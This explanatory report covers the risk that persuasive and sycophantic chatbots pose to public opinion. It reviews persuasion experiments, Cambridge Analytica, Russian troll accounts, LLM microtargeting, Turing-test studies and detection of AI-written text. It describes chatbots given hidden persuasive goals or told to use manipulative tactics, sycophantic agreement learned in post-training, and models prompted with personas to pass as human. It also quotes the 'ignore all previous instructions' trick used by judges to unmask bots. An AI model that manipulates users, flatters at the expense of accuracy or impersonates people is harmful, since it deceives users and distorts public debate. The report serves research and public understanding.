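# Persuasive and sycophantic chatbots: the risk to public opinion

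## Terms, measures and the usual size of persuasion effects

Public opinion is what a country's people collectively think about its politics and policies. Parties, newspapers, advertisers and foreign governments have long tried to influence it. Chatbots, computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language, give them a new tool with a very large audience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, put the number of users of general-purpose AI systems at almost a billion. A modern chatbot can argue a case at length, write text that passes for a person's, and agree warmly with the user. How much this matters for public opinion depends on who controls the chatbot and how its effects compare with those of leaflets and television adverts.

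### How a chatbot works

Every chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word of a passage. When a prediction is wrong, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. After enough training, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including either side of a political argument.

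A model fresh from this stage is poor at conversation and may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore add post-training, a later stage that trains the model to give answers that people or other models rate highly. A second model, called a reward model, often scores possible replies in place of human raters. Raters tend to like answers that match their own beliefs, and *PARROT* (2025), a paper on how easily models give way to users, summarises research that traces chatbot flattery to this preference.

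The company or person offering the chatbot then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. Changing it takes minutes and no retraining. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind show how much it matters in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They gave one model, Gemini 3 Pro, two system prompts. In both, the model's hidden goal was to win the user over to one side. In one, they told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

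Most people use a model through its developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse. An open-weight model is one whose files are public, so anyone can run it on their own machine instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

### Persuasion, manipulation, sycophancy and influence operations

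Suppose a government proposes a yearly tax on second homes, and an undecided voter asks a chatbot about it.

Persuasion means changing someone's attitude, belief or action through communication. If the chatbot explains what the tax would raise and what it might do to rents, and the voter comes to support it, the chatbot has persuaded her. Akbulut and colleagues call this rational persuasion when the goal is open and the person can weigh the evidence. If the chatbot instead makes up a figure for the number of families the tax would evict, or plays on the voter's fear of losing her home when she owns only one, that is manipulation, which is influence that works by deception or by bypassing a person's judgement. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion, whereas *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models,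 treats the two as overlapping. The difference matters little here, because in both accounts the test is whether the person gets a fair chance to think.

A reply is manipulative because of its method, whether or not it convinces anyone. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a chatbot used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. Some cases are hard to classify. A chatbot secretly instructed to favour the tax could make only true statements, and so be honest about the facts without being open about its purpose. Much of the evidence on chatbots concerns conversations of this kind.

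Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Asked about a tax on second homes, a sycophantic chatbot tells a supporter that the tax is overdue and an opponent that it is theft. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, note that the older sense of the word assumes a flatterer with something to gain. A language model can be sycophantic without such a motive. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates agreement from praise. A chatbot can call a voter's letter to her representative brilliant while disagreeing with every line of it.

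Of the two, agreement is the greater concern for public opinion, and its effect is easy to miss. If a chatbot makes supporters of the tax slightly more supportive and opponents slightly more opposed, the average view across all users may not change, even though the two groups have moved further apart.

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. For example, a property developers' lobby might run 400 social media accounts in the names of worried pensioners, all complaining about the tax. Even if each complaint is accurate, the lobby is deceiving readers about who wrote it.

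### Four routes to public opinion

The lobby's campaign follows the most familiar route, in which someone uses a model to write or converse under false identities. The model can write the pensioners' life stories, posts and replies to anyone who argues back. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, expects professional operators to prefer running open-weight models on their own computers, because a company that hosts a model can detect such customers and cut them off. He also thinks the design of the invented person matters more than the choice of model.

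A chatbot's owner can reach people without creating fake personas. One line in the system prompt, or a change in post-training, could tilt every answer about the tax. The voter knows she is talking to a company's chatbot, but she doesn't know about the instruction or the training change.

An outsider with no access to the chatbot can still plant material for it to repeat, in which case the chatbot's owner may also be a victim. The lobby might publish hundreds of web pages claiming that a similar tax ruined a town abroad, then wait for the chatbot to find them in a web search or for a developer to include them in training data.

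A chatbot that flatters its user by repeatedly agreeing with her may leave her with a firmer view than she started with. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan report in *Can AI persuade us?* that talking to AI systems can shift people's views, and their confidence in those views, even when nobody designed the system to persuade.

All four routes can change people's opinions, but false identities pose a separate danger because they can also misrepresent what the public thinks. If the lobby sends the finance ministry 20,000 letters from citizens who do not exist, the government may drop the tax even though no voter has changed her mind. Experiments on persuasion cannot detect this kind of faked opinion. Hinds and colleagues similarly argue that networks of accounts can create an appearance of widespread agreement. Real people may then follow the apparent majority, but that effect needs its own evidence.

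The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

### How experiments measure persuasion

To test whether talking to a chatbot changes people's opinions, researchers use random assignment, in which a computer decides by lot who has the conversation and who goes into a control group. If people chose for themselves, those who discussed the tax with a chatbot might favour it more simply because its supporters were keener to talk about it. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start in age, politics and everything else, so any later difference in their views must come from the conversation or from chance.

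The control group usually does something comparable, such as chatting with the same program about gardening. Akbulut and colleagues instead had their control group read information cards slanted towards one side. Their comparison therefore shows what a conversation added to one-sided reading, which is a stricter test than a comparison with a chat about gardening.

Every participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after the session. In a careful study, researchers ask again weeks later. The invented figures below show possible results for the tax on second homes.

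| Average agreement with the tax (invented) | Conversation about the tax (1,000 people) | Control group (1,000 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Straight after | 55 | 49 | 6 |
| One month later | 52 | 49 | 3 |

The effect straight after the conversation is 6 points, which is the first group's 7-point rise minus the 1-point rise in the control group, who heard nothing about the tax. With groups of this size, chance could put the estimate off by about 2 points in either direction. A month later, half of the effect has gone.

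Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. If the SD in this example is 25 points, the immediate effect is 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 SD, and the effect after a month is 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12 SD.

Effects in standard deviations (SD) can also be converted into votes. In an evenly split election, with a vote for a candidate counted as 1 and a vote against as 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a shift of one percentage point equals 0.02 SD, and 0.24 SD corresponds to 12 percentage points of the vote. Counting the people who cross the midpoint of the 0–100 scale gives a slightly smaller shift. If the answers follow a bell curve, the share above 50 rises from about 48 to about 58 per cent. These rough conversions help prevent the common mistake of reading 6 points of agreement as 6 per cent of voters.

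None of these calculations shows whether people were persuaded by good arguments or by tricks. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome "persuasive efficacy", even though they set out to study manipulation.

### The yardstick from campaigns before chatbots

Political scientists were running experiments of this kind on ordinary campaigning long before anyone worried about chatbots. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, brought together 49 field experiments, that is, tests on real voters during real American campaigns. Forty already existed and nine were their own. Most of the campaigns used mail, phone calls or visits to the door. The pooled results from the existing studies depend heavily on the kind of election and on the timing:

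| Setting | Average effect, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

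The top row, which is the best-known estimate, means that a campaign contact close to a general election wins over about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman regard this as zero for practical purposes, and their own experiments produced similar results. Canvassers from the organisation Working America visited voters and delivered either a political message or a placebo script, and voters in both groups later filled in surveys. In the experiments that measured opinion during the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was −0.005 SD.

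Television advertising has a slightly larger effect. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential race. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a sample of Americans to watch either current campaign adverts or a car insurance advert, then surveyed them. The political adverts moved ratings of the targeted candidate by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

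Kalla and Broockman argue that campaigns have so little effect late in a general election because voters have already absorbed the information they care to keep, rival messages are everywhere, and most people decide by the party label beside a candidate's name. Their table fits this account fairly well. Campaigns do persuade voters on ballot measures, which carry no party label. Kalla and Broockman think the same is true of primaries, though the pooled interval for primaries includes zero. Early contact can also work, before the competing messages arrive, but the effect then fades. In Ohio in 2016, canvassing in late August raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points, but the gain had vanished when the researchers surveyed the same voters again near election day. The same canvassing in the closing weeks had no detectable effect.

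Party loyalty may be only part of the reason. Broockman and Kalla later tested 291 messages in survey experiments with 113,742 people. They found that what voters already know about a candidate also limits how far a new message can move them (*Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*).

Coppock and colleagues checked whether the small averages hide large effects on particular people, or large effects that cancel out, and found little sign of either. Attack adverts worked about as well as positive ones, and the differences between Democrats, Republicans and independents were small. A simpler explanation for the small averages is that the study measured the effect of one extra advert in a race where hundreds of thousands had already aired.

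Neither study measures a whole campaign, which is their main limit as a yardstick. Many tiny effects might add up to enough to decide a close race. Kalla and Broockman also had little evidence on online advertising. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) have since tested digital adverts shown more than 1.1 million times, and again found a small effect on the vote.

Olejnik notes that short conversations with chatbots have shifted voters' preferences by more than video adverts typically do in surveys. But chatbot experiments usually measure opinion straight after the conversation, often far from election day, and canvassing in Ohio also looked powerful under those conditions. The subject matters too. A tax on second homes is more like a ballot measure than a presidential race, so a chatbot arguing about it should be compared with the 3.23 points in the bottom row of the table, or about 0.06 SD.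 Beating 0.13 points on such a question would not be enough to show that the chatbot was more persuasive than a leaflet.

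## Cambridge Analytica and the Internet Research Agency

Many people believe that Cambridge Analytica, the Internet Research Agency, or both won Donald Trump the 2016 US presidential election, and that Cambridge Analytica also delivered that year's vote for Brexit, Britain's exit from the European Union. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, held psychological profiles of millions of Facebook users and boasted of using them to sway voters. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation closely linked to the government, ran social media accounts in the names of invented Americans. Neither relied on a chatbot, but the two cases contributed a lot to the fear that chatbots will find and exploit each voter's weaknesses.

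### The quiz app and the 30 million voters

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a Facebook app called thisisyourdigitallife, which included a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it and let it read their Facebook data, including the pages and posts they had liked. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about a user's friends, unless the friends had blocked this in their privacy settings. Facebook estimated that the app gathered data on up to 87 million people, nearly 300 for every person who used it.

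Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), later used seized computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents to work out what had happened to the data. In April 2014 Facebook reduced the data apps could get about users' friends. It refused Kogan's request for a research exemption but let his app keep running through a grace period. In June his company signed a contract to sell the data, or scores derived from them, to SCL Elections, the parent company of Cambridge Analytica.

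SCL was paying for data on American voters. It already held voter files and consumer records, and it matched them to Kogan's data by name, date of birth and location. The first batches, in autumn 2014, covered 2.1 million voters, and the total eventually reached about 30 million. A matched record could combine a person's address and age with predicted scores for party, voting habits and personality. SCL then looked for groups of similar people to target with political adverts.

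SCL worked on the 2014 midterm elections and the presidential primaries of 2015 and 2016, and Cambridge Analytica then worked for the Trump campaign. The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data was used in the 2016 presidential race, but could not determine which data, if any, was used in which part of a campaign.

In April 2017 Alexander Nix, a director of SCL, signed a certificate assuring Facebook that his company had destroyed everything it had received from Kogan. The ICO found that staff had run deletion scripts but were unsure how well the scripts had worked. The scandal broke in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, a former employee, described the operation to newspapers, and Cambridge Analytica closed within weeks.

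The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, and a court fined SCL Elections £18,000 for ignoring an enforcement notice. Nix is disqualified from serving as a company director for seven years. The largest penalty was the $5 billion fine for Facebook that the US Federal Trade Commission approved in July 2019, as Silicon UK reported in *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes*. All these penalties concerned personal data or company conduct, so the authorities never had to show that anyone had voted differently.

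### From likes to adverts

Cambridge Analytica's pitch combined two claims: that likes reveal personality, and that an advert written for someone's personality persuades them better.

The evidence for the first claim is good. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues published a study of 58,000 volunteers who had shared their Facebook likes, many of whom had also taken a personality test. A statistical model learned which likes went with which answers, and could then estimate the traits of people who had never taken a test. Given one Democrat and one Republican, it correctly identified which was which 85 per cent of the time. Matz and Kosinski (2019) include sexual orientation among the traits that a computer can estimate from such records. Personality was harder to predict. For openness to experience, roughly a taste for novelty, the correlation between predicted and tested scores was 0.43,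 where 1 is a perfect match. That is impressive for a prediction based on likes, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. Campaigns also often have little reason to buy predictions of party, since many American voter files already list party registration.

The best-known evidence for the second claim is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which reports three Facebook advertising experiments that reached about 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers advertised to people whose likes were typical of extraverts or introverts, or of people high or low in openness. Adverts that matched the audience's personality drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than adverts that did not.

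Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected in a letter published in 2018 that this was not a properly randomised experiment. Within any audience, Facebook's software shows an advert to the people it expects to respond. The people who saw a matched advert may therefore have differed from those who saw a mismatched one in ways unrelated to personality. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. Even if they are right, the adverts were for beauty products and phone games, and very few of the people who saw them bought anything. Andrews (2018) reported Kosinski's view that the research showed that psychological targeting is effective for digital propaganda. But the results are weak evidence about presidential elections, because a shopper may buy lipstick on a whim, while most people have settled their vote by party long before they see an advert.

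### What the firm could actually do

The ICO also tried to reverse-engineer the company's methods and found little special about them. SCL's analysts mostly downloaded free, widely used software and tried different models until one predicted well. The predictions were somewhat accurate for the people whose data had trained the models, but probably much less accurate for anyone else. The company advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. A list from September 2015 has ten psychological data points for each of 30 million people. In internal messages, staff worried about the gap between what their bosses said in public and what the models could do.

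The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, told Parliament in October 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had not taken part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early work on membership data from the UK Independence Party. The voter data Kogan supplied could not have helped, because they covered Americans. Part of the confusion about the company's role comes from AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that placed adverts for SCL in the United States and also worked for Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign. Denham's office found that AggregateIQ's work for Vote Leave used the campaign's own data and Facebook's standard tools. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) still mistakenly describes Cambridge Analytica as involved in the Vote Leave campaign.

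Denham's letter did not clear everyone, though some newspapers reported that it did. Byline Times (2020) pointed out that she was answering a committee's specific questions, and that Brexit supporters had spun her reply into a general acquittal. The evidence is also incomplete, because several senior figures refused interviews and some of the seized devices were damaged or encrypted. The US Senate Intelligence Committee complained that it could not get the company's communications because British authorities had seized them. Denham told the UK Parliament that the Senate committee had never asked her office for them.

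Cambridge Analytica's data abuse is proven, and it was on a very large scale, but there is no comparable evidence that the company changed votes. Testing this would require knowing which voters saw which adverts and how similar voters behaved without them, and no such record has surfaced. The claim rests only on the company's sales talk, which its own staff doubted.

### The Russian accounts

The Internet Research Agency's audience is easier to study, because Twitter later published the accounts it had identified as the agency's. The polling company YouGov had already surveyed a panel of American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign. It asked the same people about their views in April and just before the election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) checked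 the feeds of 1,496 of these people for the agency's posts.

Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million American Twitter users had at least one Russian post in their feeds. But 1 per cent of their survey panel received 70 per cent of the posts, and 10 per cent received nearly all. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, so the posts went mainly to people who already supported Trump. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about 4 Russian posts a day (the median was zero), compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

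Eady and colleagues then compared changes in people's opinions with the number of Russian posts in their feeds. They found no meaningful relationship for views on eight policy issues, from health insurance to the border wall, or for how far apart people thought the candidates were. They estimated a shift in the vote of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

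These results are reassuring, but they don't rule out small effects. For nearly every opinion question, the study could rule out relationships larger than 0.2 SD. Campaign contact on ballot measures typically has an effect of about 0.06 SD, so the study could have missed an effect of ordinary size. Eady and colleagues point out that Trump's margin in Wisconsin was 0.77 points, close to the top of their interval for the effect on votes. His margin in Michigan was only about 0.3 points, and the study cannot exclude a shift that small. The better argument against a decisive effect is that the posts mostly reached committed Republicans, whose views had little room to shift.

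The study also covers only one platform, and it counts posts that could have appeared in someone's feed, whether or not the person read them. It was not a randomized experiment, and it does not address the hacking of emails, a separate part of the Russian effort. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, giving them a reason to distrust the election result.

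The agency also bought Facebook adverts, some of them meant to discourage people from voting. In one, it used the name of a Black activist group and told readers to boycott the election. It aimed this advert at users whose interests, as categorised by Facebook, included "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "African American history". This is microtargeting, which means fitting a message to a person's traits or data, but the agency did not need a personality model to do it.

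For *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) used a tool that recorded the adverts Facebook showed to about 13,500 consenting Americans in the last six weeks of the 2016 campaign. They later checked official records to see who had voted. Turnout was 65.9 per cent among people who saw at least one voter suppression advert and 67.8 per cent among otherwise similar people who saw none. The gap was about 17 percentage points among non-white voters in mostly non-white counties of closely contested states, whom the adverts had targeted, though estimates for such small groups are imprecise.

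Turnout may well be easier to change than candidate choice, so this result need not conflict with what Eady and colleagues found on Twitter. But the result is weaker than it looks. The Russian agency was only one of many undisclosed sponsors behind the adverts. The turnout gap was also no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues limited the comparison group to people who saw other political adverts, or to people who saw no political adverts. They translate the average gap into 4.7 million lost votes nationally, but they appear to have applied it to every adult in the country, including those who never saw a suppression advert.

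### Testing tailored messages

The Russian agency needed staff to write its posts, but later state operations have partly handed this work to chatbots. Language models could also remove an obstacle that Cambridge Analytica faced. No campaign can write a separate advert by hand for each of 30 million profiles, but a language model can. Whether this matters depends on how much more persuasive tailoring makes the adverts.

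Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this in 2023 without a language model, in a study that MIT News described in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They showed more than 23,000 people video adverts about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, and recorded which adverts persuaded which kinds of people. They then used the results to choose adverts for about 5,000 others. In a single-issue campaign, adverts chosen to suit the viewer were about 70 per cent more persuasive than the one advert that had worked best overall. Targeting by one trait, such as party, worked as well as adding age, ideology or moral values. In a second experiment with a different kind of campaign, the benefit of targeting was smaller.

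Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, such as age, religion and party. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote 200-word arguments, each on one of four issues. Some people read an argument tailored to between one and nine of their true traits, some read one tailored to false traits, and some read a generic one. A control group read nothing. The table gives the average gain in support over the control group, in percentage points.

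| Position argued for | Generic message | Tailored to true traits | Tailored to false traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| NATO support | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

The generic message did at least as well as the tailored one on average, and significantly better on China and NATO. Giving GPT-4 more traits did not help either. Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The most persuasive argument on an issue may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may represent the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately. Or post-training may have led it to produce a single typical view for each group, so that a message for a Democrat, for example, reads like a stereotype. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and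 colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Simchon and colleagues asked British participants to rate ten political adverts for persuasiveness and then take a test of openness, a personality trait. People gave somewhat higher ratings to adverts whose style fitted their score. The effect was smaller when ChatGPT rewrote adverts for people high or low in openness, with ratings falling by about 0.03 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of mismatch. With the older model GPT-3, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella and colleagues, 2025), found that telling people about the targeting did not remove the advantage.

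Simchon and colleagues calculate that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people, and note that elections are often decided by smaller margins. But they count people as persuaded when their rating of an advert's persuasiveness crosses the middle of the scale, and people can find an advert persuasive without changing their opinion.

### The GPT-4 debates and their correction

The study people most often cite as evidence of the persuasive power of personal data is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). It paired 900 Americans with either another person or GPT-4 for a ten-minute debate on a question such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. Participants were randomly assigned a side. Some opponents, human or machine, received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political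 affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that people ended up closer to its view were 81 per cent higher than with a human opponent without them. If 50 out of 100 people would reach a given level of agreement after debating a human, about 64 would after debating GPT-4 with the facts, and about 55 after debating it without them. In a study of this size, 55 is too close to 50 to count as a difference. Human debaters did not do detectably better when they had the same facts.

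Comparing GPT-4 with human debaters cannot show whether the personal data made the difference, because both the debater and the data change. The original paper concluded that the data did, but Salvi and colleagues had made a calculation error when comparing GPT-4 with and without the data, which is the relevant test. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues revised the result in *Author Correction*. The personal data raised the odds by an estimated 49 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a 3 per cent reduction to a 128 per cent increase, so the advantage is no longer statistically significant. They now say that this comparison alone cannot establish any benefit from personalisation, the name for microtargeting when a chatbot does it in conversation. The data may still have helped, but with only 150 debates for each type of opponent, the study was too small to tell.

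The correction removes much of the apparent conflict with Hackenburg and Margetts. The remaining differences come mostly from what each team tested. Tappin and colleagues had measured how thousands of people responded to each advert before choosing one, whereas GPT-4 had to predict what would appeal to someone from a list of traits. Targeting may depend on good data about past responses, which campaigns rarely have because people don't tell advertisers how they voted.

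Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Studies that match adverts to personality have usually asked people to judge the advert or the product, and such ratings are easier to shift than political opinions. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024), for example, people one standard deviation more extraverted would pay $33 more for an iPhone after seeing an AI-written advert aimed at extraverts. Critics of Hackenburg and Margetts, among them Matz, replied that personality is a richer guide than age or party and that a test on simple demographics was bound to find little. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that demographics strongly shape political views and are what real campaigns have on file, but agreed that better data or models might yet give tailoring an advantage.

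A profile may also be less useful in a conversation. A voter who argues with a chatbot tells it what she cares about, and the chatbot can respond to that without knowing her age or religion. A later British study with about 77,000 participants did find a small effect from personalisation.

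## Passing as human: the Turing test and the Reddit experiment

A chatbot can take over the work of the Internet Research Agency's staff only if readers believe a person is writing. For decades, no program could keep passing as human to someone who was checking for a machine, but recent language models can.

### The three-party test

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the standard test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time. Both try to pass as the person, and the judge has to say which is which. In some accounts, the machine passes if judges are right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on how well models can imitate particular people, points out that this figure comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around 2000.

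*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first version released in 2025) reports results from 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each judge saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a program, and had up to five minutes before deciding which was the human.

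The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta. For comparison, Jones and Bergen added ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o. The table shows how often judges picked each program as the human, in per cent, over 1,023 games.

| Program | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
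| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

The persona was a passage in the system prompt telling the model to write like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Models without it still had instructions to convince the judge that they were human, the rules of the game and some recent news. Adding the persona doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human. GPT-4o never got the persona in this study, so its 21 per cent doesn't show how well it could do with one. In an earlier test with a single chat partner, people judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77 per cent of the time.

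Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The 73 per cent is therefore a result for a model with a carefully selected prompt. That is the right case to study here, because anyone running fake accounts can also try several prompts and keep the best.

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asking about the other party's day, job or similar details, and probed opinions, feelings or humour in half of all games. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. Judges mostly explained their verdicts by pointing to writing style, such as a typo, or to how smoothly the conversation went. These are poor tests for a language model, because its training text is full of people chatting about their feelings and the weather. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore all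 previous instructions, but few tried this.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, or had been bored and clicking at random, the rate would have been about 50 per cent. The higher rate cannot come from guessing. The judges noticed a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the people it was up against, but usually took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. The study included ELIZA to check for random clicking, and judges correctly identified it as the machine in 77 per cent of games, so most of them were paying attention.

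Jones and Bergen attribute this to the model fitting the judges' idea of a person better than real strangers did. They add that the human players might have done just as well if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. Llama's 56 per cent is a weaker result, close to chance, but it may matter more in practice because no company can monitor an open-weight model that people run themselves.

### Longer chats and better judges

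The five-minute games typically contained only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 Prolific participants who had to keep talking for 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, Llama in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. The extra time may have helped judges a little, since Llama, the only language model in both rounds, had scored 65 per cent with Prolific participants in the shorter games, but chance could explain a drop of that size.

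Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish, which has far less training text than English and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms. In May 2026 they ran a three-party test with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. The test was less severe than its 30- to 100-minute games suggest, because players were judging one opponent while answering another, and the typical judge asked only five questions. The sample is also too small to rule out that Finns identify the human as often as two times in three.

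Bergen remarked in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models could seem human but were worse at working out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen, however, let ChatGPT write its own role instructions from the description of the game that the human players had received, adding only a rule about the length of answers. Those instructions were good enough for it to pass as human. Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person.

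No one in these studies was a trained judge. Among Jones and Bergen's participants, those who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not reliably better at spotting them. Shared experience seems to help somewhat. The students, who could ask each other about campus slang and lunch spots, did better than the Prolific workers, but they chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student 69 per cent of the time. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model used the right slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. It may therefore be harder for a bot to pass as a member of a close-knit group than as a member of the public.

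The judges also had nothing to gain from being right, and Jones and Bergen leave open whether rewards or practice would make them more accurate. Even so, the test probably overstates how well people detect bots in public debate. The judges knew that one of the two parties was a machine, had a real person for comparison, and had no task other than finding the machine. Someone reading comments under a news story has none of these advantages. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a single partner, either a person or a bot. When the partner was a bot, players were right only 60 per cent of the time, and the bots ran on older models.

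Speech was still harder to fake in early 2026. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, human judges were right 73 per cent of the time.

### Recognising machine-written text

Readers are no better at spotting AI in finished texts than in live chats. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a self-description. They were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. In another study it cites, training raised accuracy to only about 55 per cent, even though the text came from GPT-3, a much older model. Professional experience adds little. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of AI-written academic passages.

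Unlike most people, heavy users of language models can recognize machine-written text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) reports that five people who regularly wrote with such models judged 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one. Neither paraphrasing nor prompts designed to make the text sound human misled them. This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen's finding that frequent chatbot users did no better than anyone else, but the five experts had whole articles to study and could outvote each other's mistakes, while messages in the Turing test were limited to 300 characters.

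Detection software also does much better on long texts. The makers of GPTZero, a commercial detector, report 99.4 per cent accuracy, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). An outside comparison of seven detectors in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) put GPTZero at 91 per cent and the best, Pangram, at 98 per cent.

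AI is harder to detect in chat. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could pick out the human in each of 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. GPTZero was right in 89 per cent of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, in 78 per cent. The human judges in the games had been right in 55 per cent. When the chatbot had a persona, Claude's accuracy fell from 96 per cent to 59 per cent and the human judges' from 69 per cent to 40 per cent. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, probably because it looks for statistical patterns in the choice of words, which slang and typos do not hide. But it did badly on ELIZA, so it seems to recognise the output of familiar language models more than machine writing in general.

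A platform can rarely compare a suspected bot with a known human. GPTZero was 77 per cent accurate when it classified one conversation at a time. Suppose that a forum has 1,000 active accounts, 50 of them bots, and that the detector is equally likely to be wrong about a bot and about a person. It would catch about 39 bots but wrongly flag about 219 people, too many for the forum to ban accounts on that basis. Platforms can do better because they also see data such as logins and posting times.

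### The bots on r/changemyview

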